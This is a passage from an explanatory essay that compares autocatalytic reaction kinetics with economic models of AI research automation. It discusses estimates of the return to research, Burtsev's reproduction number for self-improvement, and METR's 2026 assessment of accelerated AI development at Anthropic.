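If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate kX^(p−1) rises without limit as X shrinks, so a rare product always recovers and all the competitors coexist. The amounts of two products of the same order settle at the ratio (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p)). A tenfold advantage in k becomes a hundredfold advantage in amount at p = 1/2 and a ten-billionfold advantage at p = 0.9, where coexistence means little in practice. At p = 1, the percentage growth rate no longer depends on X, and the product with the higher k eliminates the other, however small its advantage.

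Above p = 1, rare replicators are at a disadvantage. For p = 2, the equations in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* imply that a newcomer three times as efficient as the incumbent still dies out if it starts with less than a quarter of the population. Kamimura and Kaneko summarise the outcomes as survival of everyone for orders below 1, survival of the fittest at 1 and survival of the first above 1. The encyclopedia entry *Hypercycle* connects survival of the first with life having a single genetic code, because an early winner would have been almost impossible to displace.

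According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), one hypercycle can replace another if they share members. A parasite can also destroy a whole hypercycle. A parasite is a molecule that one member of the ring helps to copy but that helps no member in return. If it uses that help better than the next member in the ring does, the next member dies out and the others follow.

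These results apply to competitors of equal order. Sakref and Rivoire (2023) let the orders differ and found that a sub-exponential autocatalyst can drive out an exponential one, while the reverse is impossible in principle. For example, suppose the washout rate is 1, in suitable units of time, and the inflow contains 3 units of resource. An exponential autocatalyst with k = 1 needs at least 1 unit of resource in the reactor to keep up with the washout. Alone, it would turn 2 units into product and leave 1. A parabolic autocatalyst with k = 2 turns 2.25 units into product and leaves only 0.75, which is too little for the exponential one, so the exponential one washes out. The exponential autocatalyst can't drive out the parabolic one, because a parabolic autocatalyst grows at any level of resource if it is rare enough. With more than 5 units in the inflow, the two coexist.

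Extinction of a parabolic replicator is impossible only in the idealised equation. As Sakref and Rivoire point out, and as the DNA calculation shows, product inhibition disappears at low concentrations, so a real parabolic replicator grows exponentially when rare and can die out. The other half of the result is unaffected. In their 2024 simulations, scarce resources favoured the autocatalyst with the higher rate constant, and plentiful resources favoured the one with the higher order.

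### What happens when the pool runs down

In a closed flask, the constant pool has to give way to a shrinking one:

dX/dt = kSX^p, with S = N − X

Whatever p is, the rate falls to zero as S runs out. Take the earlier flask, with N = 1 and a seed of 0.001, but let p be 2 and k be 1 in the matching units. With a constant pool, the product would become infinite after 1,000 hours. With the real pool, integration gives

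t = 1/X₀ − 1/X + ln[(X/S) × (S₀/X₀)]

After 900 hours, product makes up only about 1% of the total. Its share reaches 10% at hour 995 and 90% at hour 1,008. At hour 1,000, when the constant-pool equation predicts a singularity, the flask contains 0.18 moles of product per litre. The equation therefore gives approximately the right time for the rapid growth, but it can't be used to calculate how much product forms.

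In the first-order flask, the percentage growth rate fell from the start. Here it is kXS, which climbs from 0.1% to 25% per hour and starts to fall only when half the pool has been used up. If AI progress had an order of 2 and a fixed pool, a rising percentage growth rate would not be evidence that the limit was far away.

A minimum time for each copying cycle would also rule out a singularity, even with an unlimited pool of starting materials. In a closed flask, the finite pool is enough to rule one out. *Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms* simulated a hypercycle under those conditions, and both of its reactions ran until they had used up their starting materials.

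## Do models of AI progress use the same equations?

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of technology, and several recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, A doubles. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ reflects how productive each researcher is.

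The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time pursue some of the same ideas and have to coordinate, so doubling their number usually doesn't double their progress. Economists therefore tend to take λ to be at most 1. If λ is 1/2, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 41%.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a team of constant size, this rate falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. If β is 1 and the team doubles efficiency in one year, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

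Because β is positive, the exponent of A is below 1, so a constant number of researchers can't keep up even exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit the equation to data, reports that between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by only 1.41%.

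### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C·A

where C is the computing power available for research. Holding C constant and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δC^λ is now constant, this is the equation dX/dt = kX^p from the previous section, with A as the product and order p = 1 + λ − β.

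The exponent can exceed 1 because A speeds up its own growth in two ways. It increases the number of researchers, which contributes λ to the exponent, and gives them more existing knowledge to build on, which contributes 1 − β. If λ is 1 and β is 0, both effects have full strength and p is 2, as in the smallest hypercycle. If β is 1, existing knowledge makes the next step neither easier nor harder, and only the number of researchers matters. With λ at 1/2, growth then follows the same law as von Kiedrowski's self-copying DNA. Researchers who duplicate one another's work slow growth in the same way as DNA strands that pair up and stop copying.

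Economists had already modeled this feedback loop with people in place of AI. Better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Doubling times shrink like this when the exponent is above 1, so such growth has happened in practice.

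Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, then four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on. Those times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

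The letter r can be confusing because papers define it differently. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first is 2 and the second is 1.5. We will call λ/β the return to research and continue to use p for the exponent.

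The return to research shows whether growth accelerates, but not how strongly. The return is 2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, but the exponent is 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

Ord also points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", because A measures how cheaply AI researchers run, not how clever they are. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model overestimates progress if AI can't do every part of the research, because twice as many AI researchers would then provide less than twice the research labour.

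### What a small difference in the exponent does

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, per year. The table compares three exponents, with k set to this rate and A starting at 1.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 55 |
| 5 | 41 | 245 | 2,900 |
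| 8 | 160 | 6,600 | 1.6 billion |
| 9 | 235 | 20,000 | 10²⁰ |

With p = 1.1, A becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 1.1), or about nine years. All three cases start with a doubling time of 7.6 months. After five years, the doubling time is 16 months for p = 0.8 and 3.4 months for p = 1.1.

After one year, though, the largest and smallest results differ by less than a fifth. Nobody can measure efficiency accurately enough to detect that difference. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole process of making a model, and these range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

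Changing k stretches or compresses the curve in time without changing its shape. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling roughly every six months, and suggest that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two, because so many AI researchers could run at once. With an initial doubling time of one month, the p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite after 14 months. The p = 0.8 curve never does, but A still grows more than a hundredfold in the first year. Progress can therefore be much faster than anything seen so far even while its doubling time is getting longer.

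### How researchers estimate the return

The simplest method divides one growth rate by another. If research labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, the percentage growth rate δL^λ A^(−β) is constant. That is possible only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

For the American economy this gives 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues get a return of 1, right on the threshold, because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year while effort triples, the return is 2.1. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, one estimate for the initial training of the largest models, the return is 0.83.

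Dividing growth rates can also give the wrong answer when neither quantity grows exponentially. Erdil and colleagues tested this on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day, and converted improvements in playing strength into gains in efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two gives an estimated return of 2.4.

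They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements, adding random fluctuations that allowed for sudden jumps, like the one Stockfish made in 2020 when it began using a neural network. They chose the values of λ and β that made the observed record most probable. This more careful method gave a return of 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1, whereas the simple method had put chess well above it. The standard error was 0.15, so a return of 1 can't be ruled out.

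For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian statistics, starting with a very wide range of possible returns and narrowing it according to how well each value explained the observed progress.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Return (median) | 90% range |
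|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the range for logic solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, lies entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a one-sentence statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. For linear programming, the median return is just above 1, but the separate medians for λ and β give an exponent just below 1.

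All these figures describe research by people, with data that mostly end before AI could contribute much. They apply to automated research only if AI researchers face the same diminishing returns. Research effort is also hard to measure. In the American data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

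Eth and Davidson built their estimate on the same figures, giving most weight to the 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as software that lets a model use tools. They thought new abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, could plausibly add another factor of two. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because a fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments researchers could run. They also noted that the computer-vision figure measures how efficiently a model can be trained, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently it can run.

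Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made similar adjustments in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's summary of this work gave about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate, leaving aside human attempts to slow it.

A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried on the forum LessWrong that others would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The worry is reasonable, because the adjustments matter as much as the data. Two adjustments, each a rough factor of two, can change an estimate by more than the difference between the estimates for computer vision and chess.

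The range of returns also leads to very different outcomes in the growth equation. If λ is 1, the exponent is 2 minus the reciprocal of the return, so returns of 0.4 and 3.6 correspond to exponents of −0.5 and 1.72. With k at 1.1, efficiency grows about fourfold in five years at the low end and becomes infinite after 15 months at the high end. Because the model allows both outcomes, it can't be used to make a forecast, though it can show what acceleration would depend on.

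### Why the simple reaction never accelerates

We can compare the reaction and the AI model directly using elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Here the input is the amount already made (A), and the output is the speed at which more appears (dA/dt). Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if the elasticity is above 1, because a 1% increase in A then raises dA/dt by more than 1%.

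In the AI model the elasticity is simply the exponent, 1 + λ − β. For the simple autocatalytic reaction, taking logarithms of dX/dt = kX(N − X) gives

log(dX/dt) = log k + log X + log(N − X)

The elasticity is the slope of this expression against log X:

1 − X/(N − X)

The 1 comes from the product acting as a catalyst. The second term comes from the shrinking pool, S, which equals N − X. In the flask with a seed of 0.001, the elasticity starts at 0.999. It falls to 0.89 when a tenth of the material has become product, to zero at the halfway point (where the reaction is fastest), and to −8 when a tenth of the pool is left.

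It never exceeds 1, whatever the rate constant or the size of the pool, which is why the percentage growth rate in that flask could only fall. In an intelligence explosion, that rate has to rise. This is true whether the term means a period of very rapid and accelerating progress, as Eth and Davidson use it, or only capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, as Cunningham and colleagues use it. The best-known autocatalytic curve can therefore describe AI progress that compounds for a while and then levels off, but not an intelligence explosion.

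A reaction of order p has an elasticity of p − X/S, so an order above 1 allows acceleration, but only until X reaches a fraction (p − 1)/p of the total. This fraction is half for p = 2 and 9% for p = 1.1.

Suppose AI research had such a pool, and that the best software possible on today's chips were 1,000 times as efficient as today's. With an exponent of 1.1 and k = 1.1, progress would accelerate for a little over three years, until software was 91 times as efficient as it is now. The doubling time would fall from 7.6 months to 5.3 over that period, then lengthen. Without a ceiling, growth with the same exponent reached infinity in nine years. If the exponent is only slightly above 1, even a ceiling that seems very distant reduces an explosion to a modest speed-up.

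The elasticity doesn't have to be constant in a model without a pool either. Ord considers the equation dA/dt = A log A, which might apply if each AI researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which falls toward 1 as A grows but always stays above it. A then eventually outgrows every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. The finite-time singularity therefore depends on assuming that growth follows a fixed power of A, an assumption modellers make largely for convenience.

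### Which terms correspond

| Autocatalytic reaction | Model of AI progress | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Product X | Algorithmic efficiency A | Chemists can measure X directly, while researchers infer A from the computing power that models need |
| Catalyst, also X | AI research labour, C·A | Adding chips increases labour even if A stays the same |
| Rate constant k | δC^λ | Companies can raise it during the process by buying chips |
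| Order p | 1 + λ − β | A known mechanism gives p, but the AI exponent is an estimate |
| Products that block one another | Duplicated effort, λ below 1 | Chemists can derive the size of the effect from how strongly the products bind |
| Reactant pool S | No direct counterpart | β slows growth but never stops it |
| Ceiling N | None | A can grow without limit |
| Uncatalysed reaction | Human research | The model leaves it out once AI does all the work |
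| Seed X₀ | Efficiency when AI takes over the research | By then people have already done most of the early work |
| Elasticity 1 − X/S | Elasticity 1 + λ − β | The first falls as the pool shrinks, while the second is constant |

The match is good for the product and the order, but poor for the pool. β also slows growth, by making research harder as efficiency rises, but it does so differently from a shrinking pool. When the reaction has used 1% of the material in the flask, the product's percentage growth rate has fallen by only 1%, so the pool has little effect at first, though it eventually stops the reaction. In Jones's equation with β = 1, the first doubling of A already halves the percentage gain that a given research staff can achieve. Each further doubling halves it again, but progress never reaches zero.

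Fitting Jones's equation to past progress therefore gives no information about where AI progress will stop. To make growth level off, a modeller has to add a ceiling and use other evidence to decide how high it should be.

The order of autocatalysis is also much easier to establish than the AI exponent. An order of 1 is unremarkable in a simple reaction, but economists call an exponent of exactly 1 a knife-edge case because it requires λ and β to be equal, and nothing obvious would make them so. Eth and Davidson suggest one way growth might stay near the knife-edge anyway. People could put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

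Chemists can check the reaction order by varying the amount of seed. Their estimate for the stirred fibres had about as wide a margin of error as the estimate for chess software, but they could also simulate the mechanism. AI researchers have only one history to work with, in which effort and efficiency have mostly risen together.

In the American productivity data, the correlation between the two is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The return to research is easier to estimate because it depends only on their ratio, but the exponent requires a separate estimate of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to seeding flasks, in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though they acknowledge that it would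 be expensive.

Even a precise estimate of the return to research might not stay correct for long. Eth and Davidson expect the return to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do. They see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above human ability, but they don't know how quickly the return will fall before software reaches it. The order of a chemical reaction can also change partway through, as it does in self-copying DNA, but a chemist who knows how strongly the strands bind can calculate the concentration at which this happens. Nobody has yet found a comparable quantity for calculating when the return to AI research will change.

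## Is AI already amplifying its own improvement?

The models in the previous section show what would follow if AI did research. By late 2026, there was also evidence of how much AI had actually sped up AI research. Most of it came from one company, Anthropic, and it suggested that the pace had roughly doubled. It is harder to establish whether that speed-up feeds on itself, because an ordinary catalyst can speed up a reaction without producing more of itself.

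### Catalyst or autocatalyst?

An autocatalyst is a catalyst that is also a product of the reaction it speeds up. AI that writes software for biologists is only an ordinary catalyst for biology, because the biologists' discoveries don't usually make the AI better. The same system is an autocatalyst if AI researchers use it to build a better one that speeds up their research further, but not if they spend the time it saves them on improving an app.

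A single measurement of speed cannot distinguish the two. In the earlier flask without a seed, a slow background reaction makes 0.001 moles of product per litre per hour, and after 42 minutes there is enough product to double the rate. In another flask, the product has no effect on the reaction, but the chemist has added enough of an outside catalyst to double the rate. At 42 minutes both flasks are running at the same speed. At three hours the autocatalytic flask is running at 20 times the background rate, while the other is still running at twice the background rate.

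By analogy, if AI has doubled the speed of AI research, AI now contributes about as much as people would without it. The analogy is loose because people and AI work on the same projects and their contributions don't simply add up. We can't tell from the doubling alone how much the next generation of AI will contribute.

Being an autocatalyst is also a low bar. The self-copying DNA with an order of 1/2 is autocatalytic, yet its percentage growth rate falls from the start. AI probably already qualifies, since Claude has sped up the code that trains AI models. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires each gain to lead to a larger one.

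### A reproduction number for research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences derives a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ

Burtsev measures AI's research capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The three terms describe what happens when that capability rises slightly.

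The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which research could become more productive when AI does the tasks 1% more cheaply. If a is 0.8, research could become 0.8% more productive.

The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this potential that gets through the development process and into the next system. An AI that proposes a thousand good experiments doesn't help much if the company only has enough chips to run ten. Closure differs from autonomy because it can be high when people check and use AI's work efficiently, and low in a fully automated process whose results keep failing their tests. It may also fall if AI produces more work than people can review.

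The last term, σ, measures how quickly research gets harder. If σ is 0.5, a 1% advance makes the next improvement 0.5% slower to find, leaving aside any extra help from AI.

If a = 0.8 and χ and σ are both 0.5, R is 0.8. A lucky breakthrough then leads to further gains 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 times its size, and the effect dies away. If the company got better at testing AI's ideas and raised χ to 0.75, R would be 1.2 and each gain would lead to a larger one.

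The number of researchers and chips doesn't appear in R. Leaving out the time it takes to build a new system, and treating the three terms as constant, capability x follows

dx/dt = r e^((χa − σ)x)

where r is the basic pace of research. Doubling r doubles the speed at every level of capability, but progress still accelerates only if χa is larger than σ. This is why fast progress isn't sufficient evidence of self-amplification: a company can double its pace by doubling r while R stays at 0.8.

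Fast progress isn't necessary either. Suppose R is 1.05, σ is 0.5 and capability rises by one unit a year. An unexpected lead then grows by only 2.5% a year, and by less after accounting for the delay between generations, which is too slow for any benchmark to detect. Burtsev concludes that researchers can't answer the question from the slope of a benchmark graph and have to estimate the gain and the rising difficulty over several development cycles.

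The chemical growth law fits the same equation. If x is the logarithm of the amount of product, X, then dX/dt = kX^p becomes dx/dt = k e^((p−1)x), so χa − σ corresponds to p − 1. Ordinary exponential autocatalysis has p = 1, so its R is 1, and R falls below 1 as the pool shrinks. In Jones's equation with AI doing all the research, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals the return to research, λ/β.

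Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7 units at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company has an R of 1 alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev calls this collective criticality, and it resembles the hypercycle, in which each member helps to copy the next. Measurements inside a single company can therefore miss part of the feedback loop.

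### How strong is the loop?

Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative values. Cunningham and colleagues tried to put real numbers into a very similar condition. They measured capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Their condition multiplies three factors:

return to research × capability elasticity × uplift per point > 1

The capability elasticity is how many points the index rises when algorithmic efficiency improves. The calculation uses 6.5, so a 1% improvement adds 0.065 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. The uplift per point is the percentage by which one more point increases the effective amount of research.

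The condition follows from Jones's equation. If efficiency rises by 1%, the index rises by 0.065 points. With an uplift of u per point, effective research effort rises by 6.5u per cent, which speeds up progress by λ × 6.5u per cent. The rising difficulty of finding ideas slows the percentage growth rate by β per cent. Growth accelerates if the speed-up is larger than the slowdown, that is, if λ/β × 6.5 × u is above 1.

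With a return to research of 1, the product of the three factors exceeds the threshold of 1 only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a reported fourfold uplift over a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That gives a u of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16) and a product of 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12.

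The fourfold figure is a weak basis for the calculation. According to The Decoder, it was the median answer when Anthropic asked 130 employees in March 2026 how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, a fourfold speed-up would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely.

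Estimates based on the amount of code produced are larger. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic assumptions to estimate how much a researcher's total output would have increased if a line of code was still worth as much as before. Output more than doubled in all of Kwa's models, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

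The table shows the product of the three factors for these uplifts, all over 16 points. The returns to research of 0.83 and 2.1 come from the lower and higher estimates of efficiency growth in the previous section, and the capability elasticity stays at 6.5.

| Uplift over 16 points | Uplift per point | Return of 0.83 | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
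| 4-fold | 9% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8-fold | 13% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The finding that AI is below the threshold depends at least as much on the assumed return to research as on estimates of Claude's usefulness. Even the eightfold increase in code is not enough to reach the threshold if the return is 1, while the survey answer is enough if the return is 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative and the uncertainty in both the data and the model vast. The 9% is an average since the launch of coding agents. They see ample evidence that the uplift per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the uplift per point could also fall if people or chips become the bottleneck. Also, the index may rise because AI gets better at optimising AI without getting much better at anything else.

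In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of a visit to Anthropic, made at the company's invitation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though companies do give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

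METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also includes models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

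Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall uncertainty was wider than the confidence interval, and it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

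METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI's share of the increase would by itself have made it 1.8 times as fast. With the pooled estimate of 1.4, that figure would be about 1.3, if the same share applied. METR thinks other causes played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

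Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

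### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The pace of progress at the frontier of the Epoch index also roughly doubled in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which introduced models trained to reason step by step around that time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training of this kind a year later, in which case coding agents need not have contributed much to its acceleration. In support, nostalgebraist points out that each company's pace doubled once, but the frontier's pace has not doubled twice, which would have made it four times the original.

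This is a good argument against reading too much into the graph, though METR may have had evidence against the argument that Anthropic redacted. Both explanations can also be partly true.

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this reading is defensible if only public models are considered. Including internal models rules it out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

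A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the scores quite well. If so, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The same post mentions that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes brought up hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

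How the points on such a graph are connected can also affect how fast progress appears. If a company releases models more often, its best score is up to date more of the time, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI deals with this in its tests for acceleration by drawing sloping lines between record-setting models instead of carrying each record forward until the next one. It processes the data in four ways and fits eight growth curves to each version.

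### From a doubling to an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws on the assessment to argue that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The argument starts by estimating how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must account for all the extra speed. If they used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate and AI's share are uncertain.

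Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this faster progress, AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, as though everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day outside. Anthropic staff informally estimate the uplift from their internal models at about twelvefold.

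The steps are reasonable, but they show only how strong the catalyst is. The condition from Cunningham and colleagues provides a rough check of whether its gains compound. METR's trend line for Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. At that rate, the seven months after the March survey would have added about 17 points to the original 16. A tenfold uplift over the total of 33 points is 7% per point, less than half of the 15% threshold. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's and that the return to research is 1. With a return of 2.1, the product would be just below 1.

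Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. AI could meet this threshold by acting as an ordinary catalyst, because the threshold doesn't require the next round of gains to be larger.

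Anthropic and METR disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a private version that the overall factor had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

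A company could also use AI to write most of its code without its models improving any faster. In Burtsev's terms, χ might be low, meaning that the code does little to improve the next model. But AI might still be helping, because as research gets harder, the company may need more help from AI just to keep up the same pace.

### Two loops with the same first year

METR's twofold acceleration is compatible with the finding that the loop is below the threshold. A loop with an R below 1 can multiply growth that comes from outside, even though it can't keep accelerating alone.

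Suppose that research effort from outside the loop, meaning people and chips, triples every year, and that efficiency would triple every year without AI's help. This is the case that gave a return to research of 1. Now let AI start to help. Putting the uplift into Jones's equation, with λ equal to β, and leaving out the effect of growing training compute on capability, the speed of progress relative to the start after t years is

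1 / (1 − R + R × 3^(−βt))

If R is below 1, this levels off at 1/(1 − R). An R of 0.5 eventually doubles the speed of progress, and the 0.56 from the calibration multiplies it by 2.3. The speed follows a logistic curve, like the acid in the flask. If outside effort stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

The next table compares a loop below the threshold with one above it. Research gets harder twice as quickly in the loop with the lower R.

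| Years since AI began to help | Speed with R = 0.8, λ = β = 1 | Speed with R = 1.2, λ = β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 32 |
| Later | Levels off at 5 | Infinite after 3.3 years |

After one year, the loop that will level off is slightly ahead, and both speeds are well within METR's confidence interval. With margins of error that wide, even the second-year figures would overlap, and by the time the difference became obvious, the explosive loop would be months from its singularity. A real loop would hit some limit before then, but the difficulty is the same as with the two flasks whose ceilings differed tenfold.

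Anthropic's recent progress is hard to explain without any acceleration or as a single jump, and METR rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Separating the effect of AI's help from that of new training methods depends largely on evidence that Anthropic has redacted. No public evidence can distinguish a one-off doubling from the start of an accelerating process.

### What companies could measure

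Most of the missing information is about the separate links in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort would give a better estimate of the return to research. The spending figures would help show whether chips or people are likely to slow the loop.

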